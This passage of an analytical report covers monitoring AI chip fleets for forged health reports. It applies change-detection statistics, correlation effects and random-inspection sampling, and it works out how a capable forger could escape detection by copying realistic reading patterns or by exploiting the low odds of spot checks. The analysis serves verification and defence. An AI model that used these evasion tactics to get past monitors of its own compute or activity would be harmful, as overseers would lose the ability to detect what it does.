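Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an attacker who knows the monitor's false-alarm limit and uses it to decide how close to normal to keep the data. Detection delay usually grows with the logarithm of γ, the average time to a false alarm, so a monitor can make γ very large with little extra delay. Against this attacker, the delay can grow in proportion to γ. The monitor would then wait about as long for a true alarm as for a false one, which makes the test practically useless.

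In their model, the damage done at each step depends on how far the data departs from normal, so an attacker who stays very close to normal does little harm per step. That is a natural assumption for a flood of network traffic, because the traffic that does the damage is also the evidence of the attack.

Forged health reports break this link because the forger can write them regardless of what the chip is doing. A chip running at full power on undeclared work can have an ordinary report, and making the report more realistic doesn't require the chip to do less of that work. This seems to me the main reason to doubt that pattern analysis alone could catch a capable owner, who has years of genuine readings from the same chips to imitate.

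The monitor can keep D above zero only if genuine reports depend on something the forger can't see or calculate. An electricity meter controlled by the monitor would help, because the forged power readings would have to add up to a total that the owner can't change. The hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel proposed would also help if nobody could imitate them.

### Why hourly reports help less than expected

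Sending reports hourly instead of daily would cut the average delay from 35 days to 41 hours if every report still supplied 0.5 units of evidence. That is slightly more than a twenty-fourth of the original delay, because keeping the same limit of one false alarm a year with 24 times as many reports raises γ to 876 million and ln(γ) to 20.6.

The formula assumes independent reports, but a chip's temperature at 3 p.m. is a good guide to its temperature at 4 p.m., because the same job is probably still running in the same room. If the chip is unusually warm that day, 24 hourly readings may provide little more evidence than one.

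Suppose each hourly reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and that this correlation fades steadily over time. For detecting a shift in the average, 24 such readings are worth about

24 × (1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 + 0.9) = 1.3

independent ones. The delay at the same 3°C error is then about 33 days, only two days shorter than with daily reports. A monitor that ignored the correlation and used the ordinary test would also get far more false alarms than it had planned for, because every warm day would look like a long run of separate warnings.

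Hourly reports are much more useful against a careless forger. If the forger drew each temperature at random from the correct range, the average and spread would be right, but the readings would jump around from hour to hour. With the same correlation of 0.9, each report would supply about 3.4 units of evidence, and a test designed for this mistake would catch it in around six hours. A forger who copied the hourly pattern from real readings would avoid this mistake.

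Combining reports from many chips raises the same problem. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 chips send forged temperatures that are about 1°C too high. The fleet's average rises by about 0.01°C, which is roughly how much it would vary by chance if all the chips were independent. In theory, a test of the fleet average would detect the forgery in about 12 days, compared with 348 days for a single chip. But a warm week or a popular new model could move the average by far more than 0.01°C. The test would also show only that something in the fleet had changed, so the monitor would still have to find the 1,000 chips.

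### Checking a random sample

Inspection works differently because it doesn't matter how realistic the reports are. If 1% of chips are falsely reported and inspectors check n chips at random, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^n

which reaches 95% at n = 299. The number is about the same for a fleet of 100,000 as for a fleet of a million, because what matters is the share of false reports.

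Rare forgeries take much more work to find by inspection. If one chip in 1,000 is falsely reported, inspectors need to check 2,995 chips. If only one in a fleet of 100,000 is, they need to check 95,000. At 10 random inspections a day, they would take 10 days on average to find the first forgery if 1% of chips were falsely reported, and about 14 years if only one chip was. Statistical tests have the advantage here because they cover every chip continuously. The CUSUM test would find that single chip in 35 days if its reported temperature was off by 3°C, but might never find it if the forger got the temperature right.

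The figure of 299 assumes that inspectors always recognize a false report when they check the chip behind it. If they recognize only half, they need to check 598 chips. How often they succeed depends on what the report falsifies. An inspector can see that a chip is missing, or that the one in the rack has the wrong serial number. But a chip that ran an undeclared job last night and is idle this morning looks like any other idle chip, so checking more chips wouldn't help. An owner with enough warning could also bring missing chips back before the visit.

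Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors also install security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stay in their data centers. Cameras could cover the time between visits and might record someone opening a server to take its key. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective. This fits past cases, in which someone who knew about the forgery usually revealed it.

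Inspectors would have to choose the 299 chips from the whole fleet, which could mean visiting nearly every data center. Checking them all in one building would be cheaper, but if the fleet were spread equally over 50 data centers and all the false reports came from one of them, inspectors who picked a building at random would have only a 2% chance of finding it.
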